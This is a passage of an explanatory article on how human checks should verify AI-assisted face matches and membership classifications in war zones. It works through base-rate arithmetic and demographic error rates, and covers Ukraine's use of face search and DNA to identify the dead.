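# Multi-step human verification of AI-assisted identification in conflict zones

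## How AI identifies people in war, and where human checks come in

Armed forces and investigators in war zones use software to propose who a person is or which group they belong to. The proposal may be based on a face, a fingerprint, a voice or mobile phone records. People may then use it to strike, detain or accuse someone, or to tell a family that a relative has died. In human verification, a person checks the proposal before anyone acts on it, and multi-step verification uses several such checks in sequence. How useful these checks are depends on what the software proposed and what each checker looks at.

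In a hypothetical case, a bus stops at an army checkpoint outside a contested town, and a soldier photographs each passenger who gets off. The soldier's screen shows an alert that one traveller's face matches that of a man wanted for making roadside bombs. The soldier compares the two pictures, decides they show the same man and radios his lieutenant, who orders the traveller's detention. Within perhaps four minutes, both soldiers have accepted the match, although the lieutenant has not seen the traveller's face.

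### From image to action

Engineers call the new photograph the probe and the set of stored images the gallery. The quality of both matters. As the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* explains, the same algorithm can be more or less accurate depending on the pictures at either end of the comparison. Collectors who follow the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Biometrics* (2014), a field manual for all the US armed services, photograph an expressionless face against a neutral background, with a level camera and no shadow or glare. A queue beside a bus at dusk rarely allows that. The manual's writers also rule out facial images as the sole means of matching identities, so the invented checkpoint, which has only a camera, already falls short of their standard. (That standard is old. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Tactical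 Employment of Biometrics* (2020) is a later edition with restricted distribution, and current practice may differ from what the public can read.)

Software turns the probe into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face, and compares it with the templates in the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold that somebody chose beforehand (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*). A high score means a close resemblance on a scale that differs from product to product, but the score is not the probability that the traveller is the wanted man.

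At a checkpoint, the gallery is a watchlist. The full US list was too large for the handheld devices of 2014, so units loaded a shorter list made for the mission. The Air Land Sea Application Center wanted units to update it daily, or at least weekly. "No match" on such a device therefore means the person resembles nobody on the short list as of its last update.

The alert includes a recommended action. The 2014 manual lists six tiers: detain; question; assess; refuse employment, training and base access; refuse base access only; and track the person's movements. Someone chose the tier earlier, based on intelligence about the wanted man. The soldier at the bus therefore learns of the supposed match and the recommended action at the same time, although the intelligence behind the action doesn't show whether the match is correct.

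A reviewer then checks the proposed identification. The US Army's *Biometrics-Enabled Intelligence* (2015), a manual for intelligence staff that the Army later released in part, leaves the immediate decision to the soldier who holds the device. An analyst should also assess whether the data make sense in the current situation, but in urgent cases this can happen after the decision. The soldier's look at two pictures may therefore be the only check before the traveller is detained. The 2014 manual is stricter about latent fingerprints, the traces people leave on objects, and requires a trained print examiner to confirm those matches.

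After the review somebody authorises an action, and somebody carries it out. These can be separate people or the same soldier.

### Comparing, searching and classifying

Software can arrive at a proposal in quite different ways, and a reviewer needs to know which one produced the proposal on the screen.

In a one-to-one comparison, a person claims an identity and the system tests the claim. *Biometric Use Cases*, an archived US Defense Department page, gives the example of a civilian visiting a military base. The gate system reads the visitor's identification token, takes a biometric sample and checks whether the two match. Engineers also call this "verification", which can be confused with verification by a human.

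The traveller did not claim an identity. The software searched the whole watchlist for his face, which is called a one-to-many search. Each extra face on the watchlist adds another chance of an accidental likeness, so, as Edakoth and colleagues point out, a search needs a higher threshold than a one-to-one comparison to give the same protection against error. Civilian law also distinguishes between the two. *Recital 17* of the EU AI Act excludes one-to-one checks from the definition of remote biometric identification, on the ground that they are likely to affect people's rights much less than systems that process large numbers of people without their active involvement.

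Some searches have no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a series of trials by the US standards institute, calls a search with a threshold of zero "investigation" and one with a higher threshold "identification". An investigative search returns the closest faces in the gallery, however weak the likeness and even if the right person isn't in the gallery. An examiner then works through the list. The software only ranks the candidates, so the examiner makes any identification rather than confirming one.

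Systems can identify people from video and voices as well as from still photos of faces. Route Fifty's *Army leans into biometric ID* (2019) reports on two US Army programmes that do this. In about a year, the video programme created some 25,000 biometric records and processed hundreds of watchlist matches.

Classification proposes that a person belongs to a group, and it can do so without a face or even a name. The legal scholar Wolf (2025) explains how this works in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. Decision-support systems are programs that propose targets, identities or actions and leave the decision to a person. Sometimes software can detect the conduct that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. More often it has to rely on proxies, which are signs that tend to go along with membership. In many wars,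 a uniform is a very good proxy. Where fighters wear no uniform, a system can combine many weak signs from communications and behaviour into a rating, and people above a chosen rating become proposed targets. Press reports about one disputed Israeli system, for instance, mention frequent changes of phone or address and a chat group shared with a known militant.

A rating built from dozens of weak signs is much harder for a reviewer to check than the traveller's face. The soldier at the bus has two pictures to compare, and fingerprints could settle whether they show the same person. The reviewer has nothing comparable to look at. Even if every sign is recorded correctly, the person may still be a civilian with an unreliable phone and a cousin in a suspect chat group.

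### Who he is, what his status is, and whether he is the man here now

Suppose fingerprints confirm that the traveller is the man on the watchlist. The soldiers now know who he is, but they don't yet know his status, or legal position in the conflict (civilian, combatant, prisoner or wounded). He may belong to an armed group, or he may be an electrician who once sold wire to one of its members. If he is the electrician, the match is correct but the watchlist entry is misleading. Comparing the photographs again wouldn't reveal this, so a check on status has to examine why his name is on the list.

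Military vocabulary can hide this gap. In the US Army's manual, "status" means one of three labels that collectors attach to the people they meet: "friendly", "neutral or unknown", and "adversary". The adversary label covers enemy combatants, but also criminals, detainees and "persons of interest", many of whom may legally be civilians. The label governs how the Army handles the data and is not a finding about whom soldiers may attack.

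The remaining question is whether the person at hand is the one the earlier steps concerned. This seems easy to answer at the checkpoint, where the traveller is standing next to the camera. But if the alert arrives an hour late, after the bus has left, a patrol has to find him again from a description of a white minibus and a brown jacket. The patrol could then stop the wrong man even though the match was right.

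Wolf argues that this is built into systems that select people first and look for them later. Locating a person always includes identifying him, because saying that he is at a certain place means saying that the person there is him. The method may change between steps. Wolf imagines a state that classifies people by their digital traces, identifies them through surveillance cameras and locates them by their phones, but a phone's position is that of whoever is carrying it. Wolf says established targeting procedures pay little attention to this because soldiers who meet a target in person usually need only one of the two judgements, either "he belongs to the group" or "he is the man we want". When software proposes people whose whereabouts nobody knows, both judgements have to be right.

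### How a match goes wrong

A false match is an identification of the wrong person. A missed match is a correct identification that the machine or a reviewer fails to make, or rejects. At a checkpoint, guards may detain an innocent traveller because of a false match or let a bomb-maker through because of a missed one.

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the commander raises it, fewer strangers will set off an alert by resembling a wanted man, but more wanted men will pass undetected, especially those with poor or old photographs. If he lowers it, the reverse happens. Better software or better pictures can reduce both errors at once. Under the US Army's manual, the threshold can be adjusted to requirements, so whoever sets it is deciding whom to put at risk long before the bus arrives.

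Vendors and testers usually quote a false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly scores as the same person. This is easily confused with the share of alerts that are wrong, which can be far larger. The difference comes largely from the base rate, the share of people examined who are actually being sought. Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows* relays a warning from NIST that the vast majority of people on camera in a crowd may be absent from the gallery. These people have no true match, so any alert they set off is false, and on most days they may be the only people on camera.

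The people who run such systems already know this. The US Army's manual notes that the Defense Department's central biometric database "does report false positives", and that the local databases on soldiers' devices are sometimes more accurate.

### Review and authorisation

At the checkpoint, the soldier reviewed the match and the lieutenant gave authorisation by radio. The lieutenant knew only that the device had shown a match and that the soldier agreed with it, so could not have noticed if the soldier was wrong about the face. The paperwork will show two names, but only the soldier checked the identification.

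The lieutenant had to decide whether the checkpoint had the authority to hold the man, whether the detention was worth the trouble it might cause in the town, and whether to wait for better evidence. An officer can refuse an action even when the identification is correct, and his name on the order records who is responsible for it. These are good reasons to require authorisation, but it can catch a false match only if the officer also looks at the evidence, which here would mean at least the two photographs and preferably the file behind the watchlist entry.

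Authorisation can also come in advance. In the 2014 tiers, the Air Land Sea Application Center told soldiers to contact higher authority before questioning someone or tracking his movements, but the entry for "detain" has no such instruction. A soldier who follows the list exactly could therefore detain the traveller without contacting a superior, under an order that somebody wrote without having seen him.

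Reviews also differ in what the reviewer checks. Someone reviewing a face match sees only pairs that the software has already scored as alike, so most of the easy cases are already gone. The reviewer can look at the same two pictures again and judge whether the match seems right, or can check something the software did not use, such as a scar, a fingerprint or the person's papers. Both are recorded as "human review". Wolf distinguishes the two for classification, calling one a plausibility test on the system's own data and the other a check on an additional feature, and the distinction also applies to faces.

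The main uses differ in their stakes and in how long a decision can wait. People identifying the dead compare a body's fingerprints, face or DNA with records of missing people, so that families can learn what happened. Soldiers at checkpoints check travellers against watchlists and decide within minutes whom to hold. War-crimes investigators look for suspects in footage, among prisoners and in physical traces. In a scenario in the US Army's manual, fingerprints on shell casings from mass graves lead to twenty prisoners of war. Staff who propose targets use software to pick out people their forces may then attack, often people no soldier has met.

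Each of these cases could include more checks. A second soldier could compare the traveller's photographs, an analyst could read the file, and a colleague could take his fingerprints. But each check takes time, during which the bus and its passengers wait in the open, and reviewers who spend longer on each case get through fewer. Each check will also occasionally reject a true match. Anyone who designs or judges such a process therefore needs to know what each added human check catches, how much time it takes, and how often it rejects a true match.

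## How many false matches to expect before anyone checks

Most alerts at a checkpoint can be wrong even if the software rarely confuses two people. Suppose 100,000 people pass the checkpoint outside the contested town in a few months. The soldiers' device holds a watchlist of 100 faces, and 50 of those people are among the travellers. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 per comparison, and the system detects 90% of the listed people who pass.

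The device therefore raises an alert for 45 of the 50. It also compares each of the other 99,950 travellers with all 100 faces on the list, which gives each traveller about a 0.1% chance of a false alert (100 × 1/100,000) and produces about 100 false alerts in total. The soldiers see about 145 alerts, and 45 of them, or about 31%, are right.

The man from the bus is one of those 145. If the soldiers know nothing else about him, there is about a 31% chance that he is the man on the watchlist before anyone compares the two pictures. A soldier who mistook the false match rate for the share of alerts that are wrong would think the chance was much higher.

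Changing one or two figures at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 5 listed people pass instead of 50 | 4 or 5 | 100 | 4% |
| All 100 listed people pass | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| The watchlist has 1,000 faces, and 50 of those people pass | 45 | 995 | 4% |
| The watchlist has 10,000 faces, and 50 of those people pass | 45 | 9,500 | 0.5% |
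| A higher threshold cuts the false match rate to 1 in a million and detection to 80% | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Even if every person on the list came through, more than half the alerts would be wrong. In a quiet season when only five of them came through, 24 alerts in 25 would be wrong, even though the device had not changed.

A tenfold longer watchlist has the same effect as a tenfold lower base rate, but a commander can control the list. Adding people who are unlikely to pass this checkpoint lowers the share of correct alerts, because each of them brings false alerts and hardly any true ones. The share would stay at 31% if a list of 1,000 faces also meant that 500 listed people passed.

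In the last row, a higher threshold cuts false alerts from 100 to 10 but raises the number of listed people who go undetected from 5 to 10. (The drop in detection is invented; the real one depends on the software and the pictures.) According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), operators usually choose a threshold to hit a particular rate of false alarms, sometimes to limit how many candidates reach the human reviewers. A threshold may therefore reflect how many reviewers were available.

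Multiplying as in the example means treating all strangers as equally easy to confuse, which they aren't. NIST instead measures errors over whole searches. Its false alarm rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold. Its miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that don't return the right person at or above the threshold. In the unchanged example, the false alarm rate is 0.1% and the miss rate is 10%.

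### Why larger galleries yield closer lookalikes

False alerts from a long list are also more convincing, because the nearest stranger on it looks more like the traveller. Roughly one person in 100 would look as much like the traveller as the nearest stranger on a list of 100 does, compared with one in 10,000 for a list of 10,000.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that larger galleries make face recognition less accurate. Pangelinan and colleagues found that similarity scores between different people rise as a gallery grows, while scores between two pictures of the same person stay much the same, so false matches become harder to tell from true ones. Vareto and colleagues tested galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people and found that the share of searches that rank the right person first drops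 by about the same amount each time the gallery doubles.

The expected number of false matches depends most on how many people in the gallery belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. Doubling the number of men on file makes searches for men less accurate and barely affects searches for women. This is a problem for a wartime watchlist, which may consist largely of young men from one region and be used on travellers who often fit the same description. Closer lookalikes also mislead people. In a photo-lineup experiment, Argueta and colleagues found that witnesses made more wrong identifications as the gallery grew.

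When the person sought in an investigative search isn't in the gallery, every name on the resulting list is wrong. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a classifier that estimates whether the top result is wrong for this reason. In tests with four face matchers, it was viable on mugshot-quality pictures and on pictures degraded by blur, low resolution, atmospheric turbulence or sunglasses. Such an estimate could give an examiner a reason to reject the whole list.

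### What the best software achieves on good pictures

Error rates on posed photographs are now very low. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, an undated vendor page, reports NIST results from a search of 12 million mugshots. The most accurate algorithm had a miss rate of 0.12% at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

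IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, announced in August that it had come first in the 2026 edition's search of 12 million mugshots. It also claimed more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in the visa and border test. The announcement gives no error rates, so readers cannot use it to estimate how many false alerts to expect. Its claims are consistent with *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), in which a scientist at another vendor found that accuracy in one-to-one mugshot comparisons had hardly changed in three years, while errors on visa and border pictures had fallen by a factor of about 1.5.

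With the error rates of that best algorithm, the checkpoint would find practically all 50 listed travellers but also raise about 300 false alerts. Only one alert in seven would be right, even though the software misses only about one listed person in 800. Those error rates are still remarkable for a search of 12 million faces. A list of 100 is much easier to search, and the operator could set a far stricter threshold for each comparison. On images typical of government use, Edakoth and colleagues put the miss rate of modern systems below 1%, with a false match rate below one in a million. At those limits, the checkpoint would get about 50 true alerts and 10 false ones, so 83% of alerts would be right. If only five travellers were listed instead of 50, two alerts in three would be wrong.

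The 31% in the example depends on the conditions. False alerts can be the exception when the photographs are good, the algorithm is recent, the list is short and enough of the people sought actually pass by.

Patrick Grother tests face recognition at NIST. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from June, Grother (2026) describes placing a 2004 portrait of himself among pictures of 12 million other people and searching with ten recent algorithms. They found him from a profile view taken ten years later and from a picture taken in 2021. He concluded that a search succeeds every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored picture isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. He added caveats, including twins and covered faces. In the checkpoint example, 99,950 of the 100,000 travellers aren't in the database, and all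 the false alerts come from them.

### Poor images, injury, age and death

Pictures taken in the field fall short of Grother's conditions in other ways too. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. The share of people the software failed to recognise fell from 9% to zero after rounding at an airport boarding gate, and from 26% to 1% in a public space. In news video, where people often turn their heads and the stored pictures are also unposed, it fell from 62% to 20%. A separate test used long lenses and cooperative subjects. The software could recognise people at 300 metres even through strong air turbulence, but accuracy dropped sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

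Bad pictures can increase false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that both rise as a face turns away from the camera. He also shows a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels producing a high score against a different person. Suppose dusk and bad angles at the checkpoint raise the false match rate to 1 in 10,000 and cut detection to 60%. The soldiers would then see 30 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

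Grother lists very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injury among the remaining sources of error in leading algorithms. Any of these could arise at a checkpoint, where a watchlist photograph might come from an old school file or show a boy who has since grown up, or a face might have burns. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's figures from April 2023, only three algorithms stayed more than 99% accurate when the gallery held 3 million templates and the two photographs were taken at least 12 years apart.

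Pictures of the dead are even less like the pictures used in these tests. After death, the muscles slacken, the skin changes colour, and swelling or decay alters the features, often on top of injury. NIST's figures come from mugshots, visa and border pictures, and video of living people, so mortuary staff can't use them to estimate how often a search will name the wrong person. They need error rates from bodies already identified by other means, such as fingerprints or DNA.

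### How errors differ between groups

Better cameras won't eliminate false matches, which arise mainly because faces are anatomically similar. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that they occur even in images of pristine quality. The false match rate depends strongly on who is in the picture, since a system usually applies one threshold to everybody.

NIST's demographic tests used a gallery of border photographs of some 350,000 people, and its examples show very uneven false alarm rates. In one, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times that for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times as high, and in a third, no group's rate is more than three times that for East European women. Part of the largest gap arises because the gallery holds more than three times as many East Asian as East European women, which creates more chances of a false match.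 The gallery holds fewer than half as many West African as East European women, so the higher rate for West African women arises because the software is worse at telling them apart.

False match rates differ between groups of people, which matters to anyone who plans a checkpoint from a vendor's headline rate. Grother reports results for men aged 20 to 35 with one algorithm, at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. Comparisons between different East European men produced a false match about once in 24,000, and comparisons between different West African men about once in 1,550. With 100 faces on the list, a commander who relied on the nominal rate would expect about 300 false alerts from 100,000 travellers. If the travellers and the people on the list were all young West African men, the commander would get about 6,200 at the measured rate.

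The widest gap comes from another NIST report, as relayed by the vendor Verihubs. At a threshold that gave 1 false match in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50, the rate for Nigerian women aged 65 and over was about 1 in 35. The same report found that miss rates differ more between algorithms than between groups. Better software therefore helps, but a buyer should ask for false match rates within the population that will pass the camera. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that uncontrolled pictures magnify the effects of uneven performance.

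### Classification from indirect signs

Software that classifies people by indirect signs, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a militant, also has a threshold for how many signs a person must show. Wolf uses invented figures to explain the dilemma in setting it. In the example, 99% of the people who show every sign belong to the armed group, but only half of the group's members show every sign, because some keep the same phone for years and others never joined the chat.

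In a hypothetical district of 100,000 people, 1,000 are members. If the commander requires a person to show every sign, the system proposes 505 people: 500 members and 5 civilians. It misses the other 500 members, so he is tempted to accept anyone who shows at least nine-tenths of the signs. Wolf says that this change finds more members and endangers more civilians, but gives no figures. If it added 300 members and 75 civilians, the system would propose 800 members and 80 civilians, up from 5 civilians before.

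Of the 375 people whom the lower threshold added, one in five is a civilian. This is easy to miss in the new total, since 91% of the 880 people proposed are members. The commander's decision affects only those 375 people, so he should judge it by their error rate rather than the average.

The base rate matters here as much as it does for faces. Suppose the same system were used in a district of equal size with only 50 members, where civilians showed the signs just as often. Requiring every sign would yield 25 members and 5 civilians, so Wolf's 99% would fall to 83%. The lower threshold would yield about 40 members and 80 civilians, so two in three people on the list would be civilians.

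A long list of weak signs is persuasive if each adds separate evidence, but one event can produce several of them, so adding more signs may not help. A family that flees shelling changes its address, may lose its phones and buy new ones, and may join a neighbourhood chat group to find out which roads are open. A militant may be in that group as well. The software would then count three or four signs of membership in a militant group, all resulting from the same shelling.

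Wolf's first precaution is to establish the share of false positives, because without it nobody can tell how many civilians a further precaution would spare. Halving the errors spares one person in every ten proposed if two proposals in ten are wrong, but only one in 200 if one in 100 is wrong. Measuring that share is much harder than testing a face recognition algorithm, where NIST already knows who is in the photographs. Testing a classifier of armed-group membership requires finding out by other means who belongs to the group, for a sample that includes ordinary civilians, and an army may have reliable information mainly about the members it already knows.

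### The errors that checks have to catch

All the false alerts in the face searches above come from lookalikes. The checkpoint can go wrong in at least five other ways, and the picture on the screen gives a reviewer little or no help with them.

| Error | How it could happen to the traveller | Can a second look at the same image catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike | He resembles the wanted man, or is his brother | Sometimes |
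| Wrong or stale record | A clerk attached the wrong name to the photograph, or a court cleared the man last year | No |
| Wrong link between person and device | The phone that put him on the list belongs to his cousin | No |
| Mistranslation | Software turned a message about wedding fireworks into one about explosives | No |
| Wrong status | He is the electrician, who sold some wire and never joined the group | No |
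| Person no longer present | The bus has left, and the patrol stops another man in a brown jacket | No |

Reviewers catch some lookalikes, though they may have no basis for a decision when the people are twins or the pictures are very poor. A patrol could check for the last error in the table by comparing the man it has stopped with the photograph, but looking again at the old image would only confirm that the earlier match was sound.

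Even carefully kept collections contain wrong records. In NIST's demographic gallery, about 0.2% of people have photographs filed under different sexes, either because they changed the sex they reported or because of a typing error. Grother also mentions people filed under two identities. When a test matches two pictures of such a person, the match can look false even though it is correct.

The 45 "true" alerts in the checkpoint example are true only in the sense that the face matches the photograph. If nine of those 45 people are on the watchlist because of a stale record or somebody else's phone, the soldiers have good grounds to stop 36 of the 145 people who set off an alert, or about one in four. A reviewer who compared the photographs again without error would reject all 100 lookalikes but still approve the nine people who should not be on the watchlist.

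## Which identifications need more than one human check

The American company Clearview AI makes software that compares an uploaded photograph with billions of pictures from the web. Ukrainian officials have used it to identify dead soldiers, check people at roadblocks, build war-crimes cases and look for missing children. Depending on the use, a false match could lead officials to tell the wrong mother that her child is dead, or it could get a man shot. The number of human checks should therefore depend on how the name will be used. *Facial Recognition*, a policy paper in the UN's digital library, supports this approach by urging policymakers to examine each application separately, because border gates, shop advertising and police investigations have very different benefits and risks.

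### When one check is enough

Whether a match needs more than one human check before anyone acts on it depends on how badly a false match would hurt the person, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the person could contest the match in time. It also depends on how low the base rate is and how much time there is to check.

A reviewer can weigh the harm of an error against its probability. Let p be the probability that the match is right, F the harm of acting on a false match, and M the harm of failing to act on a true one. Acting does less harm on average than not acting if p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently if p > F / (F + M). If the two harms are equal, the match only has to be more likely right than wrong. If acting on a false match is nine times as harmful as failing to act on a true one, the match has to be more than 90% likely to be right.

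With a 31% chance that the traveller from the bus is the wanted man, detaining him makes sense only if holding an innocent man is less than half as bad as letting a bomb-maker through. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but a commander can usually say which is worse and whether the difference is large.

The base rate determines how many checks it takes to reach the required certainty. Suppose each check at the checkpoint catches 90% of the false matches that reach it and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. (Both figures are invented.) The share of remaining matches that are right would then rise as follows:

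| Checks completed | 50 listed people among 100,000 travellers | 5 listed people among 100,000 travellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 4% |
| One | 80% | 29% |
| Two | 97% | 78% |
| Three | Over 99% | 97% |

In the quiet season, the soldiers need three checks to be as certain as they were after two in the busy season. The three checks would also reject about 27% of the listed people whom the device had correctly found. These figures are a best case because they assume that each reviewer is as likely to catch an error that earlier reviewers missed as any other error, but the same resemblance will often mislead two soldiers who look at the same pair of photographs.

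Whether someone can undo the harm affects when the checks must happen. Soldiers who mistakenly ask the traveller to stand aside for ten minutes can apologise and put him back on the bus. His objections are another check if somebody listens, since he knows his own name and may have papers to prove it. A small child can't correct a mistake this way, and neither can a man who doesn't know a drone is following him.

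When time is short, it is better to choose a milder action than to skip a check. Lack of time is the usual argument against more checks, and it is a serious one at a checkpoint that may come under fire. Soldiers there could hold the traveller briefly while a colleague brings a fingerprint reader. If they can't do even that, they have to choose between releasing him and detaining him on weak evidence, by comparing the harms of each given the evidence they have.

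One human check is probably enough when the action is mild, someone can reverse it within hours and the person can object. Other actions need at least two, and one of them should use evidence that the software didn't have. If the harm is permanent, the checks have to come before the action. Applied to five common uses, the test gives these results:

| Use | Harm of a false match | Can it be undone or contested? | Harm of a missed match | Checks that follow |
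|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuniting families | A child goes to strangers, and the real relatives may stop searching | Partly, but a small child can't object | The child stays in an institution or moves further out of reach | DNA where possible, plus a separate check of records and an interview |
| Naming the dead | A family buries a stranger, and another family goes on waiting | Partly, often after years | Relatives don't learn what happened | Fingerprints, teeth or DNA, then a second expert, then a panel that compares all the records |
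| Screening and detention | An innocent person loses their liberty and may suffer abuse | Soldiers can release the person but can't undo an injury | A dangerous person passes | One check for a brief stop; before detention, another feature and the reason for the listing |
| Accusing a war-crimes suspect | An innocent person faces threats or arrest, and the perpetrator stays free | A court can acquit, but the accusation stays online | The perpetrator escapes for now | Verified footage, a separate source for the name, and a review before anyone publishes it |
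| Attack | A civilian dies, perhaps with others nearby | No | A fighter survives and may kill | Separate checks on identity, status and presence, all before the attack |

### Reuniting families

Finding a child requires much less certainty than handing one over. The Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine (2023) credited Clearview with helping to locate 150 orphans and children without parental care. They had remained in Crimea in 2014, and prosecutors feared that Russia might deport them. The office gave no error rate, but a false match at this stage would mainly have wasted an investigator's time. A low threshold makes sense because investigators could have lost track of a child for good if they had missed a match.

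More than one check is needed once an adult arrives to collect the child. A picture from 2014 may show a toddler who is now a teenager, so a face match is weak evidence. DNA can show whether the adult is a parent. But an orphan's nearest relative may be an aunt or a cousin, whose DNA is weaker evidence, so checkers have to rely more on records and interviews. Somebody must also decide whether the adult is fit to look after the child, because a match can't show that.

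### How Ukraine used faces to name the dead

Ukraine's defence ministry began using Clearview in March 2022. By mid-April, officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2022). The IT Army, a volunteer force of hackers that takes direction from the government, said it had used the results to tell 582 families that a relative had died. It sent some families photographs of the body. The two figures don't give a success rate, since an unknown number of the searches were of prisoners.

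Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, called the messages a courtesy to the soldiers' mothers, who could then collect the bodies. He told Reuters, in an interview carried in TRT World's *Ukraine claims using facial recognition to identify slain Russian soldiers*, that families had claimed the bodies of a "high" percentage of the men recognised. He gave no number, and Reuters couldn't confirm this. He also said that Ukraine didn't use the technology on its own dead, but didn't explain why.

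In the best-documented case, Ukrainian authorities photographed the face of a dead man in Kharkiv and searched for it with Clearview, which returned several pictures of a man who looked very similar. In one, the man was shirtless and had a tattoo on his left shoulder. The BBC's *How facial recognition is identifying the dead in Ukraine* reports that the dead man had a tattoo of the same design on the same shoulder.

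The tattoo was a real second check because the face search had not used it. A stranger who looked like the dead man would be unlikely to have the same design in the same place. How unlikely depends on the design, since hundreds of men, many of them the same age, might have the same regimental emblem on their shoulders.

A New York Times report preserved in the AI Incident Database describes another case, involving two dead soldiers. One had identifying patches on his uniform. The other had none, so officials searched using only his face and found a "similar-looking man", a 33-year-old from the Russian city of Ulyanovsk. A police official said they had tried to contact the man's relatives to tell them of his death but got no response. The relatives may have been grieving or suspicious, or the man may have been alive and they took the message for a hoax.

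Replies are hard to interpret too. In one exchange that the IT Army published, a mother received a picture of a body and answered that it wasn't her son. The sender replied with a photograph of a gloved hand holding his military documents. The Post couldn't verify the conversation. A mother might answer this way because she was in denial or because she had received the wrong message, so the sender couldn't use her reaction to check the match.

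Documents that arrive with bodies from Russia are weaker proof of identity than they look. Ukraine's headquarters for prisoners of war warned families about them in January 2026. UNN's *The Coordination Headquarters warns* (2026) reports repeated cases in which a Ukrainian soldier's documents came with somebody else's body.

### INTERPOL's procedure

INTERPOL's *Disaster Victim Identification Guide* (2023) sets out a standard procedure for identifying people after disasters, including deaths in war. It lists fingerprints, teeth and DNA as the most reliable means of identification, and says serial numbers on medical implants may also be reliable. Clothing, personal descriptions and medical findings are secondary and normally only support an identification. The guide calls photographs "notoriously unreliable" and advises teams not to rely on them alone. It also treats recognition by relatives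 as unreliable, because bodies may be disfigured and the relatives are under great stress.

One team recovers the bodies, and another examines them in a mortuary. A third collects records of the missing from families, dentists and police. These teams only gather evidence. Specialists identify the dead in a separate stage, called reconciliation, by comparing the records of the bodies with those of the missing.

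During reconciliation, one member or team recommends an identification, and another verifies it independently. The case then goes to an Identification Board, which should include the heads of the fingerprint, dental, DNA and pathology sections. The board can send a case back if the evidence is insufficient. In some countries, a coroner or judge must also accept the result. Software can speed up the comparison, but INTERPOL regards it only as "a helpful tool".

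Under this procedure, the face and tattoo in Kharkiv would have been a circumstantial case for the board to weigh, and the face from Ulyanovsk only a lead. The guide allows judgement when several secondary features agree. INTERPOL's public summary is stricter, requiring a full match on DNA, teeth or fingerprints and no other information that excludes the identification.

The procedure needs records of the missing, which is a weakness in war. In 2022, Ukraine was unlikely to have a dead Russian's dental chart or a DNA sample from his mother. A face search could supply a name when there were no records to compare his fingerprints or DNA with, and the name could lead to relatives who might give a sample. This is a good reason to use face searches, and it fits Clearview's position that a match should only be a starting point. But it doesn't justify telling a family that their son is dead before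 anyone has taken the sample.

### How Ukraine identifies the dead now

Ukraine's use of Clearview kept growing. TIME's *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* later reported that more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using it and that it had helped them identify over 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. But Ukraine relies on DNA to officially confirm a dead soldier's identity.

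Ukraine applies this standard to Russian bodies as well. About 20 of them arrived among the Ukrainian dead whom Russia returned in 2025. Ukraine had sent back three when Interfax-Ukraine published *Interior Minister*. In that article, the minister, Ihor Klymenko, said his staff transferred bodies only after complete confirmation. In other cases, they were still waiting for DNA from relatives.

Ukraine had received more than 10,000 bodies in 2025 by late August, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 10,000 bodies of fallen defenders brought back to Ukraine this year* (2025). Experts there use software that helps identify people by distinctive marks. ABC News' *Ukraine buries its unknown soldiers as families wait for identification* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that by July 2026 officials had registered more than 40,000 samples from unidentified bodies and 170,000 from relatives,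 and had matched most of the bodies.

Thorough checking takes time. A DNA profile from a returned body takes 14 to 21 days on average, according to Ukrinform's *Head of Odesa Forensic Bureau explains how repatriated war dead identified*. *Identifying dead Ukrainian soldiers returned from Russia* (Ritters, 2026) reported in February that experts had identified only 700 of the 3,000 bodies in the Odesa region.

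The Associated Press story shows what this can mean for a family. Ihor Yalynych died in April 2022, and within weeks his son Stanislav recognised him in a photograph of dead soldiers on a Russian Telegram channel. The son was right, yet the family waited four years to reclaim the body. Someone could cite this as a case against demanding DNA. Most of the delay, however, had little to do with the test. Stanislav says the police left the file unprocessed for more than two years, and the match came two months after he finally gave a sample. (The police told the Associated Press only that no one had opened criminal proceedings over the identification.)

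### A DNA match that was wrong

DNA identification can also fail when everyone relies on a single comparison. Nazar Daletskyi, a Ukrainian soldier, disappeared in May 2022. His mother gave a DNA sample that month, after hearing that Russian forces might have captured him. In September, investigators in the Kharkiv region found burned remains in one car of a civilian convoy that Russian troops had shot up. The following January, the national DNA register automatically matched the remains to Daletskyi's mother, with a calculated kinship probability of 99.99987%.

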